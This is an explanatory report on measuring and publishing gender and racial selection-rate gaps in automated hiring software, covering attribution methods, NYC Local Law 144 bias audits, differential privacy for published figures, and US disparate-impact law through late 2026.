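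| Input | Shapley value | Equal surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +22 | +41 |
| Weekly hours | +14 | +11 |
| Years of education | +3 | −8 |
| Marital status | −15 | −20 |
| Total | +24 | +24 |

Under both rules, age and hours widen the gap and marital status offsets part of it. But the credit for age nearly doubles from one rule to the other, and the credit for education changes sign, although neither figure for education is statistically significant. The researchers treat an input as a source of unfairness if the difference is significant under at least three of the five rules. This is a reasonable check on the direction of each credit, but it doesn't settle the size.

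Marital status narrowed the gap here but widened one in the 2016 experiments, which used much the same census data. The results are compatible because the 2016 experiments measured a gap in selection rates and used a classifier with thirteen inputs instead of four. The claim that marital status causes the disparity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure, the program and the method.

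### Methods that need no access to the program

Outsiders often cannot run a program on altered records. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) proposed a test that uses only the data. It checks whether anyone can predict an applicant's group from the inputs. If nobody can, a program that relies only on those inputs cannot treat the groups very differently.

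They measure prediction by the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for the two groups. To see how this relates to the gap, suppose someone guesses that every selected applicant is a man and every rejected one a woman. The guess is wrong for the women who were selected and the men who were not, so:

$$\text{balanced error rate} = \frac{r_w + (1-r_m)}{2} = \frac{1-(r_m-r_w)}{2}$$

In the running example, the balanced error rate is (1 − 0.15)/2 = 0.425, slightly better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. A larger gap makes the decisions a better predictor of sex, so the best possible predictor of sex from the program's inputs limits the gap. If that predictor's balanced error rate is 0.35, no program using the same inputs can have a gap of more than 30 points.

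Feldman and colleagues also give a threshold for the four-fifths rule. If a program selects a share $\beta$ of the protected group, it can break the rule only if someone can predict group membership with a balanced error rate of $1/2 - \beta/8$ or less. If the program selects 30% of women, for example, the threshold is 0.4625. The researchers tried the test on firefighters' promotion exams, German credit records and census income data, including versions they had altered to make the groups harder to tell apart. None of the data sets that passed showed disparate impact with any of the three classifiers they used.

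A pass is only as reliable as the predictor, because a more sophisticated hiring program might recognise women's applications even if an auditor's simple model does not. A fail proves even less about a particular program, because an application can reveal sex in ways that the program ignores. The test therefore shows what disparity the data would allow, but it does not show which inputs a given program uses.

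Dutta and colleagues use the actual decisions as well. They measure disparity as mutual information, which is how many bits of information a decision reveals about a person's group. The gap in the running example is about 0.017 bits. They then measure redundant information, which is the information about the group that both an input and the decision contain, and use the Shapley value to divide it among the inputs. The two identical course marks each get half of the credit, although the model uses only one. The researchers call this a "potential" contribution because it is impossible to tell from observation alone which input the model uses.

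This method can also detect disparity that comes from outside the recorded inputs. If the decisions contain information about sex that the inputs do not, the recorded inputs cannot fully explain the disparity, and a human decision-maker may have added to it. This might be useful to an auditor of the moving company's final hires if managers had overruled the program. However, few readers can interpret bits, and the calculation requires a lot of computing when there are many inputs. The researchers tested the method only on an artificial admissions data set with three inputs.

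### Looking for applicants instead of inputs

Some methods identify which kinds of people account for a gap. *Repairing without Retraining* (Wang, Ustun and Calmon, 2019) keeps the program fixed and changes how common each kind of record is in the disadvantaged group to make the disparity as small as possible. Because this reweights complete records, it need not create impossible combinations of inputs, such as a husband who has never married. If no reweighting removes a gap in error rates, the relationship between inputs and true outcomes must differ between the groups, so the same record implies a different likelihood of the outcome for a woman than for a man.

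*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a method for finding the regions of the data where a program treats groups most differently. The auditor chooses which records to submit, learns from comparisons between members of different groups, and keeps the sign of each gap. The method is designed to avoid learning enough to copy the program, which might make a vendor more willing to cooperate. One version still works if the vendor falsifies some answers to hide a disparity, as long as each answer is more likely to be true than false.

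A region can be easier to act on than an input. If the running example's gap were concentrated among applicants with career breaks of more than two years, the employer could read those applications and check whether the program had rejected good candidates. The auditor would still need an experiment such as QII to tell whether the program was responding to the break itself or to something else those applicants had in common.

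## Publishing group disparity in a transparency report

If an employer publishes only an impact ratio of 0.67, readers cannot check it. The same ratio could come from selecting 2 of 10 women and 3 of 10 men, a gap that chance could easily explain, or from selecting 120 of 400 women and 270 of 600 men, as in the running example. A transparency report needs enough detail for readers to redo the calculation and see what the employer decided before calculating.

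### A specimen report

This specimen completes the running example with an invented set of dates and input influences.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Invitation to interview, by version 3 of the screening program |
| Dates | Applications received from 1 March to 31 May 2026 |
| Pool | All 1,000 applicants for one job, with nobody left out |
| Women | 120 of 400 selected (30%) |
| Men (comparison group) | 270 of 600 selected (45%) |
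| Signed difference | −15 points for women (95% interval −21 to −9) |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 (95% interval 0.56 to 0.79) |
| Missing records | Sex unknown for 0 applicants |
| Source of group records | Applicants' own answers, given before the decision |
| Influential inputs | Randomising career breaks narrows the gap by 6 points, and randomising years of experience narrows it by 4 |

The counts are the most useful part, because a reader can calculate the rates, the difference, the ratio and both intervals from them. The reader has to trust the report for everything else. The counts don't show whether the employer first removed 160 applicants without a certificate, so the report has to describe the pool. If the employer had inferred applicants' sex from their names, the report would also need to give the method and its error rate on people whose sex was known.

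### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city. They may use the tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results on their website. Enforcement began in July 2023. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation.

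The law sets no limit on the disparity. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 complies with this law by publishing that figure, although it may be liable under other laws.

The duty falls on the employer, even if another company built the software. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore does not cover an employer that gives a program's score and an interview 40% of the weight each, but it would if the employer raised the score's weight to 45% and cut the interview's to 35%.

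The auditor calculates each category's selection rate or, if the tool produces scores, its scoring rate, which is the share of the category that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest category's rate to get an impact ratio. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios in the city's example. The summary must include the number of applicants in each category and the number whose sex or race is unknown, but it does not have to include confidence intervals, job titles or influential inputs.

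The city's example contains a mistake in its figures for Hispanic applicants. In the table by race, the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, or 50%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.97. In the table of combined categories, it selected 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women. Together that is 172 of 395, or 44%, which gives a ratio of 0.84. The 13 extra people in the first table cannot account for 32 extra selections. The two tables agree for every other race.

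An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary still gives the category's size and selection rate. In the city's example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.79 for Native American or Alaska Native women. The auditor could have omitted it, because there were only 17 women in this group, or 0.7% of the applicants. The exemption has a reason, since a ratio based on so few people is unreliable. The tool selected 7 of the 17, and one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. But reliability depends on the number of people in a group, not on their share of the data. The rule requires a ratio for a group of five in a pool of 200, yet it lets the auditor omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 in a pool of 100,000, even though that group's selection rate has a standard error of only about one percentage point.

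Auditors normally use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. They may pool records from several employers, and an employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed whatever records it had. Pooling can hide a gap in a single job, as it did in the pymetrics data. If there are too few historical records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rules define only as non-historical data. Auditors may also exclude some records, such as those from a particular period, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that they must disclose such choices.

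### What employers published

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students, acting as job seekers, spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching for audit reports from 391 employers. Wright and colleagues (2024) verified the results in *Null Compliance* and counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates, with only 11 employers having published both.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

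Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But some employers apparently do not publish their audits, so the published ratios may understate how common low ratios are. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8 and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They do not claim to have proved that employers hide bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so, because fines for one violation a day come to at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

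Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits from 44 reports published up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure is a share of audits, whereas the earlier nine in 386 is a share of ratios, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. If 3% of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of all audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

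Some reports in the larger collection also lack basic information or contain inconsistent figures. The researchers could not find the job or position in 62% of the audits, or the date the employer began using the tool in 86%, although the law requires that date. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Some reports had selection rates that did not match the counts in the same table. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports. Two of these do not show how the tool treats real applicants, because one relied on scores from a random number generator and the other had equal selection rates for every group.

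Missing records were the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several audits they far outnumbered the applicants with records. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected $s$ of a group's $n$ known members, and $x$ people have no record, the group's true selection rate $r$ lies between two limits:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

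Both limits assume that all the people whose group is unknown belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. In the city's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 44%, which is 0.84 times the rate for white applicants. Another 250 people had no recorded race or sex. The limits on the rate for Black applicants are therefore 27% and 66%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27 if the rate for white applicants stayed the same.

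The 250 people probably don't all belong to one group. If 38 of them were Black, in line with Black applicants' share of the known records, the ratio could still be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.94. In the published audits, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if everyone with a missing record belonged to one group, and 28% could be if the missing records were split in proportion to the known ones. The 28% figure is more useful, and it is high enough that a report with many missing records should print the possible range beside each ratio.

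### Enforcement and the law in late 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has relied mainly on complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the department had received few complaints, was not expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and had received no new resources when the law passed. The shortage of complaints is poor evidence of compliance, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they do not know exists.

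The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a critical review of this work in December 2025. Hoodline (2026) reported that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools during the review period, and that the auditors found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among the companies they examined. A technology firm's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city had found only one problem when it reviewed 32 companies, and that only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls reached the right place. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

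According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, so null compliance hampers the regulator as well as researchers. The department accepted most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which was published by a firm that conducts these bias audits.

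The law remains in force in late 2026, and the department that enforces it has a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, as well as more staff, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to make an inventory of their automated employment decision tools before the department contacts them. Levine has said that the city will emphasise enforcing its existing laws on AI, as The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October.

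A bill introduced in the spring would create a city AI office with an online complaint portal, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Neither would change the figures employers must calculate. A public register of tools and audits would probably do more to reduce null compliance than a better complaint system. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository of audits, which would also stop employers from overwriting last year's report with this year's.

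### A government department's fairness analysis

The UK Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to flag possible fraud in claims for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. In February 2024, it analysed how the model treated different groups, and it later released the analysis in response to a freedom of information request. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that the department had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" and that the system showed bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had not yet analysed race, sex or religion. It defended the system partly by saying that a human makes the final decision.

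New York's reports give figures for race and sex but usually not for age or disability. The British analysis covered age and disability, but the released version withheld details of which groups fared worse. A finding that a disparity is statistically significant is of little use without the size of the gap.

A department has good reason to keep some details of a fraud model secret, such as the inputs that raise a claimant's score. Selection rates by age are much less sensitive, because a fraudster who learned that the model flags 4% of one age group and 3% of another could do little with the information.

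### What auditors can see

New York's rules do not specify how an auditor should get access to a tool or what evidence to collect. Employers usually license their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data or the workings of its software.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the company tests its own system and the auditor checks the evidence. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out audits under the New York law, base their framework on verification, partly because an auditor who runs the tests then has to judge their own work. They accept that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. For group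 disparity, the auditor should at least recalculate the rates from individual records, which takes very little time and would catch the mismatched figures that Gerchick and colleagues found.

Researchers and journalists usually have to accept whatever data an organisation offers. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other healthcare coverage. They compared three kinds of access: aggregate statistics, individual records with the model's decisions, and individual records without those decisions. They found that limiting or anonymising individual records can greatly increase the error in measured gaps, even though measuring a gap is one of the simplest tasks in auditing.

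Suppose the employer in the running example protects its applicants' privacy by giving a researcher only a random tenth of the records, from 40 women and 60 men. The researcher's estimate of the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so it might show no gap. The four exact counts would show the gap exactly and reveal less about each person. Zaccour and colleagues warn that an organisation can claim to be transparent while releasing poor data that hides disparities.

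Some checks, however, require more than counts. A researcher needs individual records to see whether the gap disappears within departments, and control over the program's inputs to test the influences in the last row of the specimen.

### Privacy and small groups

Even a table of counts can reveal an individual's result. If a report shows that the program selected neither of the two Native American women who applied, anyone who knows that a colleague was one of them learns that she was rejected. Comparing two versions of a report can also reveal a result. If the original shows 120 selections among 400 women and a corrected version shows 120 among 401, the added woman was rejected.

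Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to the published figures. A method satisfies it at level $\varepsilon$ if changing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$. The factor is about 2.7 at $\varepsilon = 1$, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection.

The amount of noise depends on how far one record can move the figure, which is called its sensitivity. Changing the decision on one woman in the running example moves the women's rate by 1/400, or 0.25 points, and changing the decision on one man moves the men's rate by 1/600. The sensitivity of group disparity is therefore 1 divided by the size of the smaller group. (This assumes that the change does not move anyone from one group to the other, which would alter both rates.)

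The standard method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Its scale $b$, which is also the average size of the noise, equals the sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$. The chance that the noise exceeds a limit $t$ in either direction is:

$$P(|\text{noise}| > t) = e^{-t/b}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise added to the 15-point gap would average 0.25 points and exceed one point about 2% of the time. The noise would be much smaller than the sampling error of about 3 points, so privacy would be a weak excuse for not publishing the gap.

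Printing the exact counts beside the noisy gap would let readers calculate the exact gap. The employer can instead add noise to the four counts of selected and rejected women and men, then calculate every other figure from the noisy counts. Changing one record can lower one count by one and raise another by one, so each count needs noise with a scale of 2 people at $\varepsilon = 1$. This would typically move the gap by about half a point, and readers could still redo every calculation.

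Datta and colleagues considered the noise needed to publish an input's influence on group disparity. An influence is the difference between two gaps, so its sensitivity is twice that of a single gap, or $2/n$ when the smaller group has $n$ people. They treated an influence as no longer useful if the noise exceeded 0.5 percentage points, and reported the chance of that much noise for each group in the census data at $\varepsilon = 1$. With a scale of $2/n$, the chance should be $e^{-0.005n/2}$, or $e^{-n/400}$. The last column below applies this formula.

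| Group | Size of smaller group | Printed chance | Recalculated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men or women | 10,771 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| White | 4,745 | Almost 0 | 0.0007% |
| Black | 3,124 | Almost 0 | 0.04% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,039 | 0.006% | 7% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 311 | 8% | 46% |
| Other | 271 | 13% | 51% |

The printed figures are far too low for the small groups. All of them except the one for white people match the formula $2e^{-n/100}$, apart from rounding. Using a scale of $1/(2n)$ instead of $2/n$ and then doubling the result would give this formula, so the most likely explanation is that someone put the 2 on the wrong side of the fraction. With the correct scale, the printed 8% for 311 people would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 3, which is much weaker protection than the paper describes.

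The paper also discusses sampling, which can strengthen privacy because any one person might not be in the sample. But sampling cannot explain the low figures. According to the theorem that Datta and colleagues cite, a method with $\varepsilon = 1$ that runs on a random fraction $f$ of the records satisfies differential privacy at level $2f$ for the whole data set. To keep the total at 1, they would have to sample half of the records, or about 156 of the 311 people. The scale of the noise would then double to about $4/311$, and the chance of the noise exceeding 0.5 points would rise from 46% to 68%.

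The correction changes the paper's numbers more than its conclusions. Datta and colleagues already warned that estimates for small racial groups would be very noisy, and the noise is still negligible for groups of several thousand. Half a point is a strict limit, given that the largest influences they found were 9 points. For 311 people, the noise would average 0.64 points, too little to hide a 9-point influence.

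A full report needs more noise than the table suggests, because the table covers only one published influence. When an operator publishes several figures about the same people, the figures' $\varepsilon$ values add up. The income classifier had 13 inputs, so publishing all their influences with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 would leave each with an $\varepsilon$ of 1/13. For the group of 311, the noise on each influence would then average 8.4 points, almost as much as the largest influence in the paper. An operator with a small group to protect could publish the gap and the one or two influences that matter most, and give the full set to an overseer bound by confidentiality.

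## Deciding what a disparity proves in law

Suppose a woman whom the screening program rejected sues the employer under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. Her lawyers have the counts for all 1,000 applicants and a 15-point gap that chance is very unlikely to explain. That is enough to start a case but not to win it. Congress wrote the test for disparate impact into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's legal advisers, sets out its three steps:

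1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

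Since *Griggs*, courts have not required a woman who claims disparate impact to prove that anyone meant to disadvantage women, although the Justice Department now wants to make likely intent part of the test again.

### A gap caused by an identified practice

Group disparity matters most at the first step, if it measures the right thing. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that most cannery workers were nonwhite while most employees in other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that these percentages were not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice behind the imbalance. Congress overrode another part of the decision in 1991 but kept this requirement. Selection rates are better evidence than workforce percentages because they compare people who applied for the same job and went through the same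 process.

The applicant still has to decide which practice to challenge. If she challenges the whole program, the gap in its selection rates is direct evidence, but she needs the rates from before any recruiter changed the list. She could instead challenge one criterion. In the specimen report, randomising career breaks narrows the gap by 6 points, which supports a claim about career breaks but leaves 9 points unexplained. Under the statute, a plaintiff can also treat a decision process as a single practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis.

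The employer might answer that the gap disappears within departments that applicants chose freely. The two sides can also disagree about whom to compare. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. The comparison population could be Brooklyn, which the firefighters serve, or all of New York City, from which they apply. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population, but courts have sometimes accepted figures for the general population. Courts also have to choose between statistical tests when two respectable ones give conflicting results.

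### Job-relatedness and business necessity

Selection rates do not help with the second step. The 1978 federal guidelines recognise three other kinds of evidence for it. A criterion-related study checks whether scores predict performance at work. Content validity means the test contains a representative part of the job, such as lifting at a moving company. Construct validity means the test measures a characteristic, such as spatial reasoning, that matters for doing the job well.

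A criterion-related study is the natural choice for the screening program. The employer could score its current employees and compare the scores with their later performance, although bias in supervisors' ratings would weaken the result. Even a good study of the total score might not reveal an unnecessary input. If only test results and experience predict performance, the program could pass even though its use of career breaks excluded women without improving its predictions.

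Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", so lawyers argue about how much evidence an employer needs. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 essential items of documentation in the guidelines for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It considers this far more than the statute requires.

### An alternative with a smaller gap

At the third step, the applicant needs a second set of selection rates, from a different way of choosing. Suppose her expert retrains the program without career breaks and has both versions pick 390 of the same 1,000 applicants. The expert also tests both on 1,000 past employees whose performance is known and whose records neither version used in training. These figures are invented:

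| | Current program | Without career breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 120 of 400 (30%) | 144 of 400 (36%) |
| Men selected | 270 of 600 (45%) | 246 of 600 (41%) |
| Group disparity | 15 points | 5 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Correct predictions about past employees | 780 of 1,000 | 772 of 1,000 |

The alternative removes two thirds of the gap and costs 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. To see whether that loss could be chance, the expert looks at the employees on whom the versions disagree. Suppose the current program alone is right about 60 people and the alternative alone is right about 52. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is then:

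$$0.008 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{60+52}{1000^2}} \approx 0.008 \pm 0.021$$

The current program could be anywhere from 1.3 points less accurate to 2.9 points more accurate than the alternative. The applicant can argue that the current program hasn't been shown to be better, but she has the burden of proof at this step, and the employer can reply that the alternative hasn't been shown to be as good. She could try to narrow the interval with more test data, or argue that a loss of 0.8 points makes no practical difference to the business.

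Whether an alternative is "equally effective" also depends on its cost. Deleting an input costs little, but interviewing all 1,000 applicants, which would remove the program's gap, might cost more than the employer could reasonably spend.

Developers who train many models on the same data often get several with almost the same accuracy but different decisions, which makes alternatives easier to find. But if an expert trains 200 versions and reports the one with the smallest gap, that gap will be small partly by chance for these applicants. Testing the chosen version on new applicants would show how much of the improvement lasts.

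An employer can run these tests before anyone sues, but a rejected applicant needs the program and its training data, which she would normally have to seek through the court. In lending, as Watkins and colleagues describe, regulators may ask a bank to show that its model is the least discriminatory of those that give it enough value. If the bank finds a better model, it must adopt that model and assess it from the beginning.

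### Why 0.8 is not a pass mark

Software that decides whether there is disparate impact by comparing an impact ratio with 0.8 skips most of this test. Watkins and colleagues blame a confusion between three things called disparate impact: a body of law, a court's finding that someone broke it, and a metric. The metric comes from Feldman and colleagues, who define a data set as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.8 times the majority's.

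The original rule described what federal agencies would generally regard as evidence of disparate impact in employment cases. Computer scientists turned it into the metric by treating that evidence as a definition, extending it from jobs to any yes-or-no decision, reducing several groups to two, and comparing against the majority instead of the group with the highest rate. The last change can reverse a result. In the earlier split by ethnic group, Hispanic applicants' rate of 37.5% is 0.94 times the rate for white applicants, the largest group, but only 0.68 times the rate for Asian applicants, the group with the highest rate.

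A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and courts give more weight to significance tests than to the ratio. In the earlier samples, the gap with a ratio of 0.96 was statistically significant and the one with a ratio of 0.75 was not.

In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues examined seven fairness tools and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas, an open-source audit package, gave a group a "pass" when its false positive rate was between 80% and 125% of the reference group's, although the four-fifths rule concerns selection rates. In its Audit-AI package, pymetrics described 0.8 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforced. Only Fairlearn had no threshold, and one data scientist who could not find one there took 0.8 from AIF360 instead.

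Treating 0.8 as a target can expose an employer to lawsuits. In the running example, the employer could reach a ratio of 0.803 by taking interviews from 16 men and giving them to 16 women, and the software would then report a pass. But the selection rates would be 34% for women and 42% for men, a gap of 8 points with a z of 2.6, so a woman could still establish the statistical part of a disparate-impact claim. The 16 men could also sue, because the employer took away their interviews based on their sex.

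Courts start from the same selection rates that the metric compares, and a ratio shows the size of a gap, which a significance test does not. Watkins and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. Software should report the counts, the ratio and its confidence interval, without drawing a legal conclusion.

### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order says such liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination where groups' outcomes differ. The Justice Department quoted that phrase when it announced its 2026 opinion. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the department and the EEOC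 to drop disparate impact from their own civil rights work.

The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, then asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency had interpreted them. On June 9, 2026, the Office answered that they were not. Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race to avoid them. The Office reasons that because the government may not discriminate by race, it may not pressure employers into doing so.

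The Office reads Title VII's disparate-impact provisions as a way of uncovering hidden intent, with liability only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It took this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court interpreted part of the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. The Office did not conclude that the provisions must be discarded, but its reading would make each step harder for the rejected applicant.

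| Step | Justice Department's reading | Likely effect in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | The applicant must allege facts showing that the practice caused the gap when she first files | She would need to know how the program works before a court had given her access to it |
| Job-relatedness | Practices are presumptively job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones fail | The employer could say that people without career breaks have fresher skills, with no validation study |
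| Alternative | An alternative whose cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable is not enough | The uncertainty about 0.8 points of accuracy would probably defeat her |

On July 1, EEO Leaders, a group of former officials that includes the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises its five arguments. The group points out that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that refers to effects. It argues that the Supreme Court has long applied the rules on intent and impact together without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the Office relied on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined. It rejects the presumption of job-relatedness as contrary to the statute. It adds that the Office offered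 no evidence that employers feel pressure to decide by race, and that *Callais* concerned the drawing of electoral districts. It also warns that employers could use the opinion to justify untested AI screening, against which disparate-impact law is one of the few safeguards.

The former officials have the better argument on the second step. In 1991 Congress amended the statute to make the employer "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely removes that burden. *Griggs* also weighs against the Office, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that those findings were doubtful, given the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests. Those facts make discriminatory intent plausible, but the Supreme Court did not rest its decision on it.

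Other federal bodies have also retreated from disparate impact. The Justice Department removed it from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the Education Department would treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and in effect make companies decide by race. On October 28, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. OPM deleted the 1978 guidelines from its hiring rules but kept the requirement that federal employment practices be job-related.

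### The planned end of the 1978 guidelines

In late 2026, the EEOC planned to rescind its own version of the guidelines but had not yet done so. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency's published plan projected a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027. The White House was reviewing the proposal in October, but no news of a final rule had appeared by early December. Dates in such plans often slip, so the guidelines should be treated as withdrawn only once a final rule takes effect.

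Rescinding the guidelines would remove the official method for proving that a test is job-related, but employers challenged in court would still have to prove it. Judges might continue to use the guidelines' principles because decades of research and case law support them. An employer that threw away its validation records could therefore lose the evidence it needs for its defence.

A separate EEOC plan matters more for calculating group disparity because it would end the requirement that employers keep records for analysing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, neither an auditor nor the employer can count how many women and men a program selected. In July, the EEOC (2026) also proposed to end the annual reports in which larger employers give the sex, race and national origin of their staff by job category. Those reports cover workforces rather than applicants,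 so they could not have revealed the 15-point gap.

### The statute, private lawsuits and state law

None of these changes amends Title VII. The opinion binds federal agencies, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026), but it is not a court ruling. The rejected applicant can still sue, and a judge would apply the statute and the Supreme Court's precedents. The opinion could still affect her case indirectly, because a court may find its arguments persuasive. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) predicts that those arguments will appear in future challenges to disparate-impact liability. She would also have less help, since the EEOC no longer pursues disparate-impact cases.

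States have their own discrimination laws. In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, responded to the federal changes with joint guidance, the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate-impact liability constitutional and write that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. They also recommend that organisations collect data to check that their practices are fair. The guidance creates no new duties, but it shows employers in those states that officials still intend to enforce the existing ones.

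Some states have added rules on automated decisions. California's rules for employers took effect in October 2025. Under them, an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, as is its response to the results. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring if it has a discriminatory effect. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on October 1, 2026 and bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. An employer there could not defend the 15-point gap by saying that the software made the decision. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no limit on them.

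### *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known lawsuit over automated hiring shows how hard the first step can be. Derek Mobley and other job applicants are suing the software company Workday in federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Their claims concern features that compare applications with job requirements or suggest past applicants to recruiters. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed people with age claims to join a collective action, and more than 15,000 did. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that in June 2026 the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

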